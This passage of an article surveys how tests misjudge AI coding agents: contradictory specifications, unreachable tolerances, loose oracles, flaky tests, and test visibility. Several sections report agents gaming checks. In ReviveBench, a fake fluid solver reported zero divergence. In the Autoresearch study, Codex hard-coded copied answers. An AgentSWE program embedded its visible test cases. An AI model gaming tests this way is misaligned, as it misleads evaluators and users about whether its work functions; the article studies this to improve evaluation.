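| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. | False fail |
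| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature. | False pass |

The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Low coverage can let incorrect software pass, so the headline figure of 30%, which includes these cases, is not a rate of false fails.

A task about tables of contents shows how a test can contradict its specification. The agent has to write a method, `to_markdown()`, that turns an entry into a line of text. The prompt describes the format down to the individual spaces and gives examples. In the following lines, `·` stands for a space:

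```
Example in the prompt:        ·|·Chapter·1·|·1
Expected result in the test:  ··|·Chapter·1·|·1
```

The test compares the whole line exactly, so a program that reproduces the prompt's example fails because it returns 16 characters and the test requires 17. Passing requires adding a second space, which violates the prompt, so no correct program can pass. The same mismatch appears in an example that begins with two asterisks. Making the test ignore leading spaces would let the correct program pass, but the test would no longer check spacing that the prompt explicitly prescribes. A sound repair has to correct either the prompt or the test, whichever is mistaken.

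OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. The company suggests that the underlying problem is where the tasks came from. Developers wrote the issues and tests to collaborate with each other, often over long discussions, and not as self-contained exam questions.

### Repairing the specification

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, and Reflection AI revised the benchmark. They repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). In 141 of these tasks, the main problem was that the tests required something the instruction didn't state, and in 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. In one of those 15, a function should take one part of a web page as input according to the instruction, but the test passes it a whole document.

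The researchers repaired the instructions rather than loosening the tests, reasoning that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. An instruction had to state any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how the original developers achieved it. If stating the missing detail would have given away the solution, they discarded the task. To check a revised instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the revision only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

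For example, one task required agents to make vuls, a program that looks for vulnerable software, list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, vuls had to use the name of its folder. Agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". None of the agent configurations the researchers had tried solved the original task. After the researchers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried succeeded.

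On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of eleven systems scored 87.2%. False fails may explain only part of the gap between these scores and the earlier 80.3%, because the models were newer, the researchers had discarded some tasks, and a clearer instruction can make a task easier as well as fairer.

### Accuracy that the prescribed method cannot reach

A numerical program rarely gives exactly the reference answer, so tests usually accept any result within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight for the method that the specification prescribes, even a correct implementation fails.

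Suppose a specification asks for the area under one arch of a sine curve, calculated with the trapezium rule, which cuts the area into strips with straight tops. With the 100 strips it specifies, this method gives about 1.99984, but the exact area is 2. A test that requires an answer within 0.0001 of 2 would reject every program that follows the specification. Running the test on the reference implementation may not reveal the mistake, because that implementation may use the exact formula.

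Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found tests that failed correct software in their own benchmark, ReviveBench. Ten of its tasks ask agents to restore scientific software that no longer runs. Another thirteen ask them to build engineering or business software, such as a circuit simulator, from a specification. A hidden program called a verifier grades the result. While building and auditing the verifiers, the researchers logged 28 defects. Of these, 24 made a verifier reject correct work, two made one accept incorrect work, and the researchers do not classify the other two. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model.

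These counts do not show how many verdicts were wrong, so they are not error rates. The imbalance may also reflect how the researchers found the defects, since people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

To avoid unreachable tolerances, they solve every test case by the prescribed method and measure the error. When they first did this, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods did not meet. They deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold was reachable.

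### When independent solutions agree against the oracle

If several independently written programs give the same answer and it differs from the oracle's, the oracle is worth checking. In one ReviveBench task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

In another task, the agents had to write software for industrial controllers, which read their inputs and update their outputs in repeated cycles. Three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle ahead of the reference implementation's. The reference implementation contradicted the worked example in the specification. The researchers had missed this because they used that implementation both to generate the expected answers and to check the tests. They now recommend adding a few expected answers worked out by hand.

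Repeated failures by one model can also suggest that the tests are wrong. Claude Opus 5 failed the same two of 31 checks on a drawing program at all five settings of reasoning effort. Both failures came from defects in the verifier. After the researchers corrected the defects, the model passed all 31 checks at every setting.

Agreement among models does not prove that the oracle is wrong. Four models once agreed on the area of a shape, but the reference answer was right. The shape's outline crossed itself, and the code that produced the reference answer had repaired it before measuring, while the grading code had not. Models may also share a mistake, especially if they learned from similar material. Liu and colleagues therefore treat agreement only as a reason to check the specification, the data and the grading code.

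### Numbers that a program reports about itself

The more serious of ReviveBench's two false passes occurred in a task where the agent had to write a program that simulates a moving fluid, normally by dividing space into a grid and solving equations on it. One check concerned divergence, which measures how much more fluid flows out of a point than into it. Divergence should be zero for a fluid that cannot be compressed. The verifier read the value that the program reported instead of calculating it from the simulated flow.

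One agent submitted a 134-line program with no grid. It evaluated solution formulas printed in the specification and always reported zero divergence. The program failed because one field in its output had the wrong name. When Liu and colleagues changed only that name, it passed every check. They withdrew an earlier claim that high scores on this task showed that models could write real fluid solvers. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the task had not required them to.

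The remedy is to recompute any reported quantity from the program's actual output. ReviveBench did this in a circuit-layout task, where the verifier measures the wire length itself. But in the fluid-dynamics task, recomputing the divergence would probably not be enough, because a program that merely copies the exact formulas from the specification would also produce a flow with zero divergence and pass. The verifier would also need test cases whose solutions do not appear in the specification.

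The other false pass came from three checks that tolerated errors they shouldn't have. They gave full marks when at least 90% of the cases were correct, so 12 correct circuits out of 13 were enough, even when the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong.

### Unstable tests

*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines a flaky test as one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. The cause may be random data, a delay, or a difference in the computer or network used to run the test. According to the same paper, reading a test is often not enough to identify flakiness, because the test code may not contain the necessary information.

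Small chances of random failure add up over a large suite. ProgramBench's zstd test fails by chance about once in 256 runs. If a suite contained ten tests like it, a correct program would fail at least one of them in about 4% of runs.

Correct software often fails because of faults in the system that runs the tests. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one tool started up to 128 parallel processes for small test files and then crashed without running any tests. For many tasks in Go, the verifier ran every test in the project and sometimes ran out of memory or time. In 16 tasks that they discarded, the list of required tests named a whole file, so an unrelated or flaky failure anywhere in that file would make a correct solution fail. Some faults occur on every run. In one task, the old verifier could not install the hidden tests if the agent had edited a particular file, which every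 correct solution had to edit.

Agents may add to the problem when they write the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests written by agents and by people in open-source projects. It found random or otherwise unpredictable elements in 5.2% of the agents' tests and 3.1% of those written by people. These elements are warning signs found by an automatic search of the code, not observed failures.

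Evaluators usually repeat a failed test as a precaution. If it passes the second time, the first failure is suspect, but the evaluator still has to find out why the result changed. The program itself may be unstable, for instance because two of its processes sometimes interfere with each other, and accepting any pass would then hide a real defect.

### Tests written with and without rules

A tester has to guess the expected result for any input that the specification does not cover. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how often tests based on such guesses reject correct programs. AI models wrote small Python functions from short descriptions. Another model then wrote tests for each function under one of two conditions. In the first, it received only the short description and an instruction to test invalid inputs and unusual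 cases. In the second, it also received the full specification as a list of rules and wrote one test per rule.

For three functions with tricky behaviour, the tests written without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while the tests written with the rules never did. Only 3 of 36 expected results in the first group were wrong, but one wrong result is enough to reject a correct program. All three were for a function that turns column numbers into spreadsheet letters, so that 1 becomes A. The specification covers only positive numbers, but the model also tested zero and required an error, while the reference implementation returns an empty string.

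The researchers repeated the experiment with functions from widely used software, so that they were not the ones deciding what counted as correct:

| Source of the correct behaviour | Correct programs rejected, without rules | Correct programs rejected, with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Python's standard library | 68% (23 of 34) | 0% |
| The same, with a weaker model writing the tests | 47% | 35% |
| Python's packaging library | 100% (4 of 4) | 0% |
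| Two machine-learning and language libraries | 0% | 0% |

The result for the packaging library is based on only two correct programs, each judged twice. The size of the effect varies with the functions tested, and rules help less when the model that writes the tests misapplies them. The model given the rules also had more information than the model without them, which could not have known, for example, how the standard library treats a backslash. Asking a model to test unusual cases without supplying the expected behaviour invites it to make up requirements.

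The format of the specification mattered much less than its content. On another set of functions, tests based on an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of 30 faulty programs, and tests based on a list caught all 30. Tests based on a plan that the model made without the specification caught two.

Haeri and Ghelichi also had a model derive the rules from the short description. With a plain request, the resulting tests rejected no correct programs but caught only 47% of the faulty ones. When the request emphasised errors and limits, the tests caught all the faulty programs but rejected correct ones in 33% of checks. One rule the model invented required a Roman numeral converter to reject lower-case letters. But tests based only on the written rules never cover important inputs that the specification omits.

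### Adapting the tests to the program

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, with 150 tasks that maintainers of open-source projects wrote for their own software. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so they specify less and correct solutions can differ more.

Each task author tests the grading with two solutions. The author first writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted, which would be a false pass. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the original one. If the grading rejects it, that is a false fail, and the author makes the grading less rigid. These solutions are only samples, and an agent may write a valid alternative that the author didn't think of.

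For complex tasks, Cognition also uses a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the tests, or sometimes the program itself, to fit details of the agent's solution such as function names and error message wording. The edited tests then run as usual. In the pylint task, such a tool could replace `get_annotation` with whatever name the agent had chosen.

Cognition claims an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but it words the claim in two ways. In the summary, it claims an 81% lower "false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition defines false positives as wrong solutions that pass. Further down the same page, it claims 81% fewer "misclassification errors" than "other leading benchmarks". Those errors would also include correct solutions that fail, so only the second claim would show a reduction in false fails.

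Adapting a test can also create new errors. Aggarwal and Hu's relaxation experiment gives an idea of the risk, although they did not study mutagent. They asked a model to loosen the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. For comparison, they had the model loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had considered unfair, and 29% of 417 failed solutions passed. Most of the solutions that passed in this comparison came from five tasks. In four of these, the solutions the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

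Aggarwal and Hu checked that each loosened test rejected the unrepaired code and accepted the original fix, along with other solutions that had passed before. But a test can meet these conditions and still be too loose. One of theirs accepted any full file path that contained the name "pylint", including a wrong one in a temporary folder. They therefore treat the number of newly accepted solutions as an upper limit on how many correct solutions the original tests had rejected.

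Changing a name is fairly safe if the agent's program has a function that does the same job. If the agent solved the problem without a separate function, the adapting model has to write one, and the test then partly checks the adapting model's code. A model that edits the program may accidentally repair a defect. If it sees the program's output while editing the expected results, it may copy a wrong answer into the test. The adapted tests may also be stricter for some agents than for others on the same task. An evaluator could look for such errors by running the deliberately wrong solution against every adapted version of the tests, since a version that accepts it is too weak.

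## Defective software that passes the tests

A defective program can pass its tests for three main reasons. The tests may not include an input that exposes the defect, they may include one but check the result too loosely, or they may not measure the property that is defective, such as speed.

Suppose the note service writes its export in batches of 100 notes and omits deleted notes from only the first batch. A deleted note then disappears from the list and the search results, but a user with 150 notes may still find it in the export. The deletion test shown earlier passes because it creates only one note, so the export never has a second batch.

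Now suppose instead that every export contains the deleted notes, and that the suite checks the export after a deletion only like this:

```python
reply = client.get("/export")
assert reply.status_code == 200
```

A web server uses the code 200 to report success. The test triggers the fault, and the reply contains the deleted note, but the test passes because it checks for the code 200 and not the reply's text.

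The service might also meet all four requirements but take a minute to search ten thousand notes, store passwords in plain text or consist of code that nobody can safely change. The specification doesn't mention these properties, so the pass is technically correct, though the customer would probably still call the service defective. More tests based on this specification would not catch the slow search until someone decides how fast a search must be and adds that requirement.

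### The arithmetic of untried inputs

Suppose that a fault shows on a fraction *p* of all inputs and that a tester draws inputs at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Share of inputs that show the fault | 100 tests all miss it | 300 tests all miss it | 1,000 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
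| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a fault affects a small fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss it is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which is about 5% when *pn* is 3. A 95% chance of catching the fault therefore takes about 3/*p* tests, or 300 for a 1% fault and 30,000 for a fault that affects one input in 10,000. A service with a million requests a day would hit the rarer fault about 100 times a day, although 1,000 random tests would probably have missed it. The formula assumes that the oracle detects every wrong result, so a loose oracle makes a miss more likely.

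Hand-written tests can do much better than randomly drawn ones. The log-in mutant with `<` instead of `<=` goes wrong only on the fifth attempt. If a tester drew attempt numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, *p* would be 0.1%. A set of 100 such tests would miss the fault nine times out of ten, while a single test at the limit catches it.

They can also do worse, because tests by the same author tend to share assumptions. A thousand tests that each start with an empty account and create a few notes will never expose the faulty second batch of the export.

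Sometimes the simplest input is one of the few that hide a fault. The programmer Dan Luu had agents write software for the compression format Zstd in 2026, and many of them got this formula wrong:

```
Correct:  byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
Wrong:    byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00
```

The correct version adds the first byte, 256 times the second byte and 32,512 (`7F00` in base 16). The wrong version replaces the last addition with `|`, which combines two numbers bit by bit. If the bytes are 5 and 0, both versions give 32,517. If they are 5 and 1, the correct result is 32,773, but the wrong version still gives 32,517. They agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128, so a test with a random second byte would catch the mistake more than 99% of the time, but someone writing a simple example by hand may well choose zero.

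### Adding tests to existing benchmarks

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used HumanEval to show the effect of untried inputs. HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, was then one of the most widely used benchmarks for code-writing models. The paper introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to each problem. ChatGPT suggested about 30 inputs per problem, and EvalPlus made small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. A reference solution supplied the expected results. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

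One problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The result happened to come out sorted for the original test inputs, but not when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

The scores of nearly all 26 models fell, and some changed places:

| Model | Problems solved, original tests | Problems solved, with added tests |
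|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Most of the added tests were unnecessary. Liu, Xia and colleagues also made a smaller version of the suite, mainly by keeping tests that other models' incorrect programs had failed. With only 16 tests per problem, it lowered the scores almost as much as the full version. The researchers also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions. One, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had revealed the error.

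*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later added tests to SWE-bench Verified too. A language model wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

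Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, altered the behaviour of the correct fixes. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix still passed every test. The test suites for those tasks have gaps, but an agent won't necessarily make the mistakes that the gaps would hide. When Li and colleagues added tests to close the gaps, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0%.

Their example concerns two functions in Django. `escape()` replaces certain characters in a text with codes, so that a browser displays them safely, and `urlize()` turns web addresses in the escaped text into links. The task was to change the format of the codes. One agent changed `escape()` but did not update `urlize()` to handle the new format. The original tests checked only the output of `escape()`, so the patch passed.

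Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong depend heavily on which tests are added. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong, but this figure includes only patches for the 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where it found weak tests. With the added tests, the score of the top agent in the paper's comparison fell by only one percentage point.

Some of the new rejections may be false fails. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The original fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches that passed the original tests do not. The added test uses a non-text password, such as a whole number, and rejects all 25. It is debatable whether these patches are wrong, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords. To reduce this problem, they had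 a model find and loosen tests that were too closely tied to the original fix.

### Utilities rebuilt from their manuals

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents using Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux command-line utilities, including the search tool `grep`, the text viewer `less` and the build tool `make`. The agents worked from the manuals, without running the original programs or reading their code. They listed the features in each manual, wrote tests for each feature, and then wrote the program and repeatedly audited it. The researchers also added public tests where they existed.

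The agents' own tests were often too loose. The `less` program accepted eleven options and then ignored them, and some tests checked only that it accepted an option, not that the option had any effect. At that stage the program passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, and four rounds of auditing had also missed the problem. An oracle can be too loose in other ways, as when ReviveBench's verifier accepted, without checking, the figure that a fluid simulation reported about itself.

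The agents' version of `make` passed all the tests they had written for it and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other programs with it, including the database PostgreSQL. Adding the missing features took about another week.

Shafique and colleagues then compared the finished programs with the originals by fuzzing. They used two methods:

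- The older method sends random data to the program and switches options on and off at random. The researchers used 4,280 inputs, from less than a kilobyte to 100 megabytes long.
- The newer method, with a tool called AFL++, starts from sample inputs and alters them. When an altered input reaches code that earlier inputs did not, the tool keeps it and alters it further.

In both cases the oracle detects only crashes and hangs. The researchers traced each failure to its cause and counted each cause once per program. They found 15 crashes and 4 hangs in the original utilities, and 2 crashes and 3 hangs in the agents' versions:

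| Program | Failure in the agents' version | Cause | Does the original share the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dc`, a calculator | Hang | A short input can request a number with hundreds of thousands of digits. | Yes |
| `grep` | Hang | The regex library uses huge amounts of memory on some patterns. | Yes |
| `ptx`, which makes word indexes | Crash | The regex library runs out of memory of another kind, the call stack. | Yes |
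| `ptx` | Hang | The agents chose a slow method. | No, it hangs for another reason |
| `tnftp`, which transfers files | Crash | The library for editing typed commands mishandles an unmatched quotation mark. | Yes |

The slow method in `ptx` was the only new mistake. Several of the originals' crashes came from out-of-bounds memory reads, and the agents' code had no such errors of its own.

Shafique and colleagues conclude that the agents' versions were typically as reliable as the originals and often more so, but this holds only if reliability means not crashing or hanging. The fuzzers didn't check the output, so a version of `grep` that never found anything would have passed as long as it didn't crash or hang. A program can also avoid a crash by doing less. The original `tnftp` crashed on some characters outside the basic English set, while the agents' version silently discards all such characters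 when a user types them.

### When a difference from the original is a defect

The utility `tac` prints the lines of a file in reverse order and can also split the file at every match of a user-supplied regular expression. The original crashed on one complicated expression and hung on another. The agents' version uses the same regex library but did neither, because it selects a stricter syntax and rejects expressions with stacked repetition signs, such as `a**`, before the library tries to match them.

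Whether the stricter syntax is a defect depends on the specification. Shafique and colleagues use the manual as the specification and don't require output identical to the original's, so the syntax is wrong only if, according to the manual, such expressions should work. ProgramBench uses the original program as the specification, so the agents' version would fail a test containing an expression that only the original accepts.

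The stricter syntax harms nobody when it rejects an expression that crashes the original, but it presumably also rejects expressions of the same form that the original handles without trouble, and existing scripts may contain them. Rejecting those is a defect if the new `tac` has to replace the old one on existing computers. If people will only write new scripts for it, a clear error message may be better than the original's behaviour. A differential test, which runs both programs on the same input and compares the results, would reveal the difference, but someone would still have to decide which program is right.

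### Zstd and the choice of testing technique

Luu's Zstd experiment tested whether agents write more correct software when their instructions name a testing technique. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and worked from the public Zstd specification, without internet access. Luu tried 26 prompts, such as "Use test-driven development" and "Use property-based testing", and four longer sets of instructions known as skills. Luu ran each one 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort. The score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

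No technique did much better than the others, and agents with no testing instructions scored well above average. Adding "Make no mistakes" made no noticeable difference. Agents told to use test-driven development, which means writing the tests before the code, wrote twice as many tests but scored below average.

Luu read what the agents had done and found that they had mostly used the techniques superficially:

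| Technique | What it is for | What the agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | Comparing independently written programs | Wrote the same code twice, including the same bug |
| Property-based testing, with the QuickCheck library | Checking general rules on many generated inputs | Wrote very simple checks, and in 63 of 160 runs checked only one rule |
| Fuzzing | Finding failures with random inputs | Sent random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid |
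| Formal proof, with the Verus tool | Proving that the code meets its specification | Proved simple facts about arithmetic, some of which merely restated their assumptions |

The fuzzing result shows that *p* depends heavily on how the tester draws inputs. A fault in decompression may affect many valid files, but random bytes almost never form a valid file, so they almost never reach the faulty code. In 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, the agents instead generated random inputs with the right structure, and about half of those runs found real bugs.

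Agents often knew where the risks were but chose inputs that hid the mistakes. Zstd stores some of its data in reverse order, and many programs read it the wrong way round. One agent identified this as a risk, worked through the problem separately and wrote a test. But the test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the faulty program passed. Zstd can also split data into four streams, with a table that gives their positions. Some agents tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up could still produce the right output.

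Luu's own short skill was designed to prevent such mistakes by having agents list likely errors and misreadings before writing the program, then choose inputs for which these would give different results. It scored highest, but the agents ignored parts of it, and Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. The experiment covers one model and one task, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

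The hidden tests also have limits. They check cases that follow fairly easily from the specification, not rare faults that can remain in software for years. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Luu removed one test that only about 10% of agents had passed on the first attempt. The official Zstd program also failed it, and the specification turned out to be ambiguous on that point.

### Speed and security

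Functional tests rarely detect slowness unless a program exceeds a time limit. The agents' version of `ptx` took about 10 minutes to index a 100-megabyte file that the original indexed in 15 seconds. A file of only 2.6 megabytes also took more than 10 minutes if it had no line breaks, because the work for each word grew with the length of the file. A test with a short file would have revealed neither problem. The agents had explicit instructions to avoid unnecessarily slow methods.

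A large test suite can also miss security faults, because triggering them often takes input that no ordinary user would send. In another experiment, Luu had agents rebuild the document converter Pandoc in various programming languages and graded the results with tests from ProgramBench. An extra check, which took Luu only a few seconds to request, then found memory errors in all the C programs and all but one of the C++ programs. One C program read memory outside the permitted range when a table in the input file was cut off partway through.

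### Tests and human reviewers

Maintainability, or how easily programmers can understand and change the code, is harder to test automatically. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with the judgment of human reviewers.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged.

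Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems or similar faults. Most of these problems had nothing to do with the software's behaviour. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, while the developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the 18 tasks themselves. Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate of false passes.

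In one task, the model had to write a function that calls another function on every element of a list. The model's version returned the list and skipped empty positions, while the developers' version returned nothing and didn't skip them. No test covered either difference, and the instructions didn't settle which behaviour was right. METR counted the model's function as correct.

In the second and larger study, METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model, though they may sometimes have guessed. They decided whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes.

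The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. METR estimates that, even after the adjustment, the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

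The gap ranged from 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 43 for the testing tool pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may partly reflect that person's standards.

A rejection doesn't show that a patch behaves incorrectly. Maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't solve the problem, broke other code or were of poor quality, and only the first two reasons concern behaviour. The human baseline also shows that maintainers sometimes reject code their own project has used for years. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches.

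A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on these old versions of the code, so they relied largely on reading it, and reviewers miss many defects that way. If a maintainer thinks that a passing patch gives a wrong result, the best way to confirm it is to find an input that produces that result. The maintainer can then add the input to the suite, with an expected result that the specification supports.

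## What changes when the builder can see the tests or their results

The next coding agent can run a project's tests to find out what still needs fixing, and an evaluator can run the same tests afterwards to judge the result. These uses conflict because an agent that works on a program until a test passes will deliver a program that passes it, whether or not the rest of the behaviour is right.

### Four degrees of exposure

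An evaluator can show the building agent more or less of a suite. Suppose that the note service's export still contains a deleted note. The agent might then learn the following from the deletion test:

| What the agent can see | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The whole test | The text of the note, the three places where the test looks for it, and every condition |
| Names and verdicts | `test_deleted_note_is_gone` failed |
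| Failure messages | The word "quokka" appeared in a response that should not contain it |
| Nothing | Only what the specification and the agent's own tests reveal |

The line between seeing the tests and seeing only their results is not sharp. A test's name can reveal the expected result, as when a table layout test has "cell height is 34px" in its name. A failure message often prints the expected text beside the actual text, and an agent can sometimes copy the expected text without building the feature that should produce it. The number of attempts also matters, because an agent that can resubmit freely learns something even when the only feedback is "fail".

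García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. The agents wrote software for simulated devices under one of four conditions:

- one attempt, without testing tools
- one submission, after as much testing of their own as they liked
- repeated submissions, each answered only with "pass" or "fail"
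- repeated submissions, each answered with a detailed failure report

In the easiest task, a pump must start when a tank's level falls below 30, stop when it rises above 80, and otherwise stay as it was. An agent can easily test the two limits, forget the range between them and believe its program is finished. When the agents had only their own tests, GPT-5.4 still passed the hidden tests in 14 of 15 runs across the five tasks, while the smallest model passed in none.

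A score therefore means little without a description of the feedback the agent received. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that researchers report how detailed the feedback was, how many rounds the agent had, and whether the feedback came from public or hidden tests.

### How exposure helps the agent

Agents usually score higher when they can see the tests. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents write a whole project from a description. Showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full test suite raised its pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of projects that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Some of this gain may come from better software and some from fitting the code to these particular tests. The pass rates can't be used to tell how much comes from each, because the model was scored on the same tests it saw.

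*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) avoids this problem. Its agents extend a project through a series of requests, and the tests for the current request always stay hidden. When the agents could read the tests for earlier requests, the pass rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 rose by four to five percentage points. The old tests showed when a change broke an existing feature and revealed names and conventions that the later tests relied on.

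Those conventions matter because a hidden test may fail before it checks any behaviour, as happened with pylint's `get_annotation`. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which also has agents add features in stages, 1,304 stages failed the hidden tests, and in 236 of them the hidden suite did not compile. The researchers blamed the agent for 228 of these compilation failures, 61% of which involved a mismatch such as a missing function or a parameter of the wrong type. Such a failure is fair only if the specification gave the name or type.

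Failure messages help with repairs. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) gave agents web projects of 20 successive tasks and allowed one retry after a failure. GLM-5 passed 25.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 44.5% once it could retry with the error messages. This increase exaggerates the effect on a single task, because a second failure ends the project and one successful retry can therefore let the agent attempt many later tasks. Counted directly, 45.1% of retries by a weaker model, MiniMax M2.7, succeeded in three kinds of project. No agent retried without seeing the errors, so some of these successes may be due simply to the second attempt.

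### Why a suite that steered the work is weaker evidence

Suppose that an agent writes 20 versions of a program, and each handles 70% of the required behaviour. The agent scores them with 50 tests drawn at random from that behaviour. By chance alone, the scores vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

If an agent builds 20 equally good versions whose scores vary independently around 70%, the best score is on average about 1.87 standard deviations, or 12 points, above the mean. The agent would submit a version that scores about 82% on these tests but would score about 70% on a fresh set.

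Real versions share most of their code, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and choosing among them has a smaller effect. But agents also edit the program in response to particular failures, which raises the visible score directly. A repair may correct the general fault or only the case in the test. For example, an agent that sees the deletion test fail on the export could fix only the first batch of 100 notes and stop once the test passes.

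The builder also stops getting feedback once its program passes every visible test. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that between 5.6% and 18.8% of programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones. In one group, all 55 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the model revised none of them. Five of these programs then failed the hidden tests, and allowing more rounds of revision would not have helped them.

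The gap between visible and held-out scores can be very large when the builder sees only a few cases. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build other AI agents. Eleven runs ended with a score of at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of the eleven programs had its two visible cases written into the code. Errors and time-outs caused many of the failures. More than half of the held-out executions that the researchers traced ended in an invalid result, nearly always for one of these two reasons.

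Detailed failure reports can lead to the same kind of fitting. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that identify verses of the Quran in transcripts of recitations. In their first study, the failure reports included the expected answers. Each of OpenAI Codex's three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, most of them copied answers, while Claude Code's programs contained none. In the second study, the researchers withheld the answers, added a hidden test set, told the agents about it and isolated the runs from each other. The copying stopped, but it is unclear which change stopped it because the researchers made all four at once.

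A visible score is still useful for choosing between programs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden scores for 14 models on 21 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. The programs scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases. But among a model's eight attempts at a task, the one with the best visible score had a hidden score on average 6.4 points higher than a random attempt, about half of the gain from picking the attempt with the best hidden score. The two scores also ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth by hidden score but fifth by visible score, which was 35 points higher.

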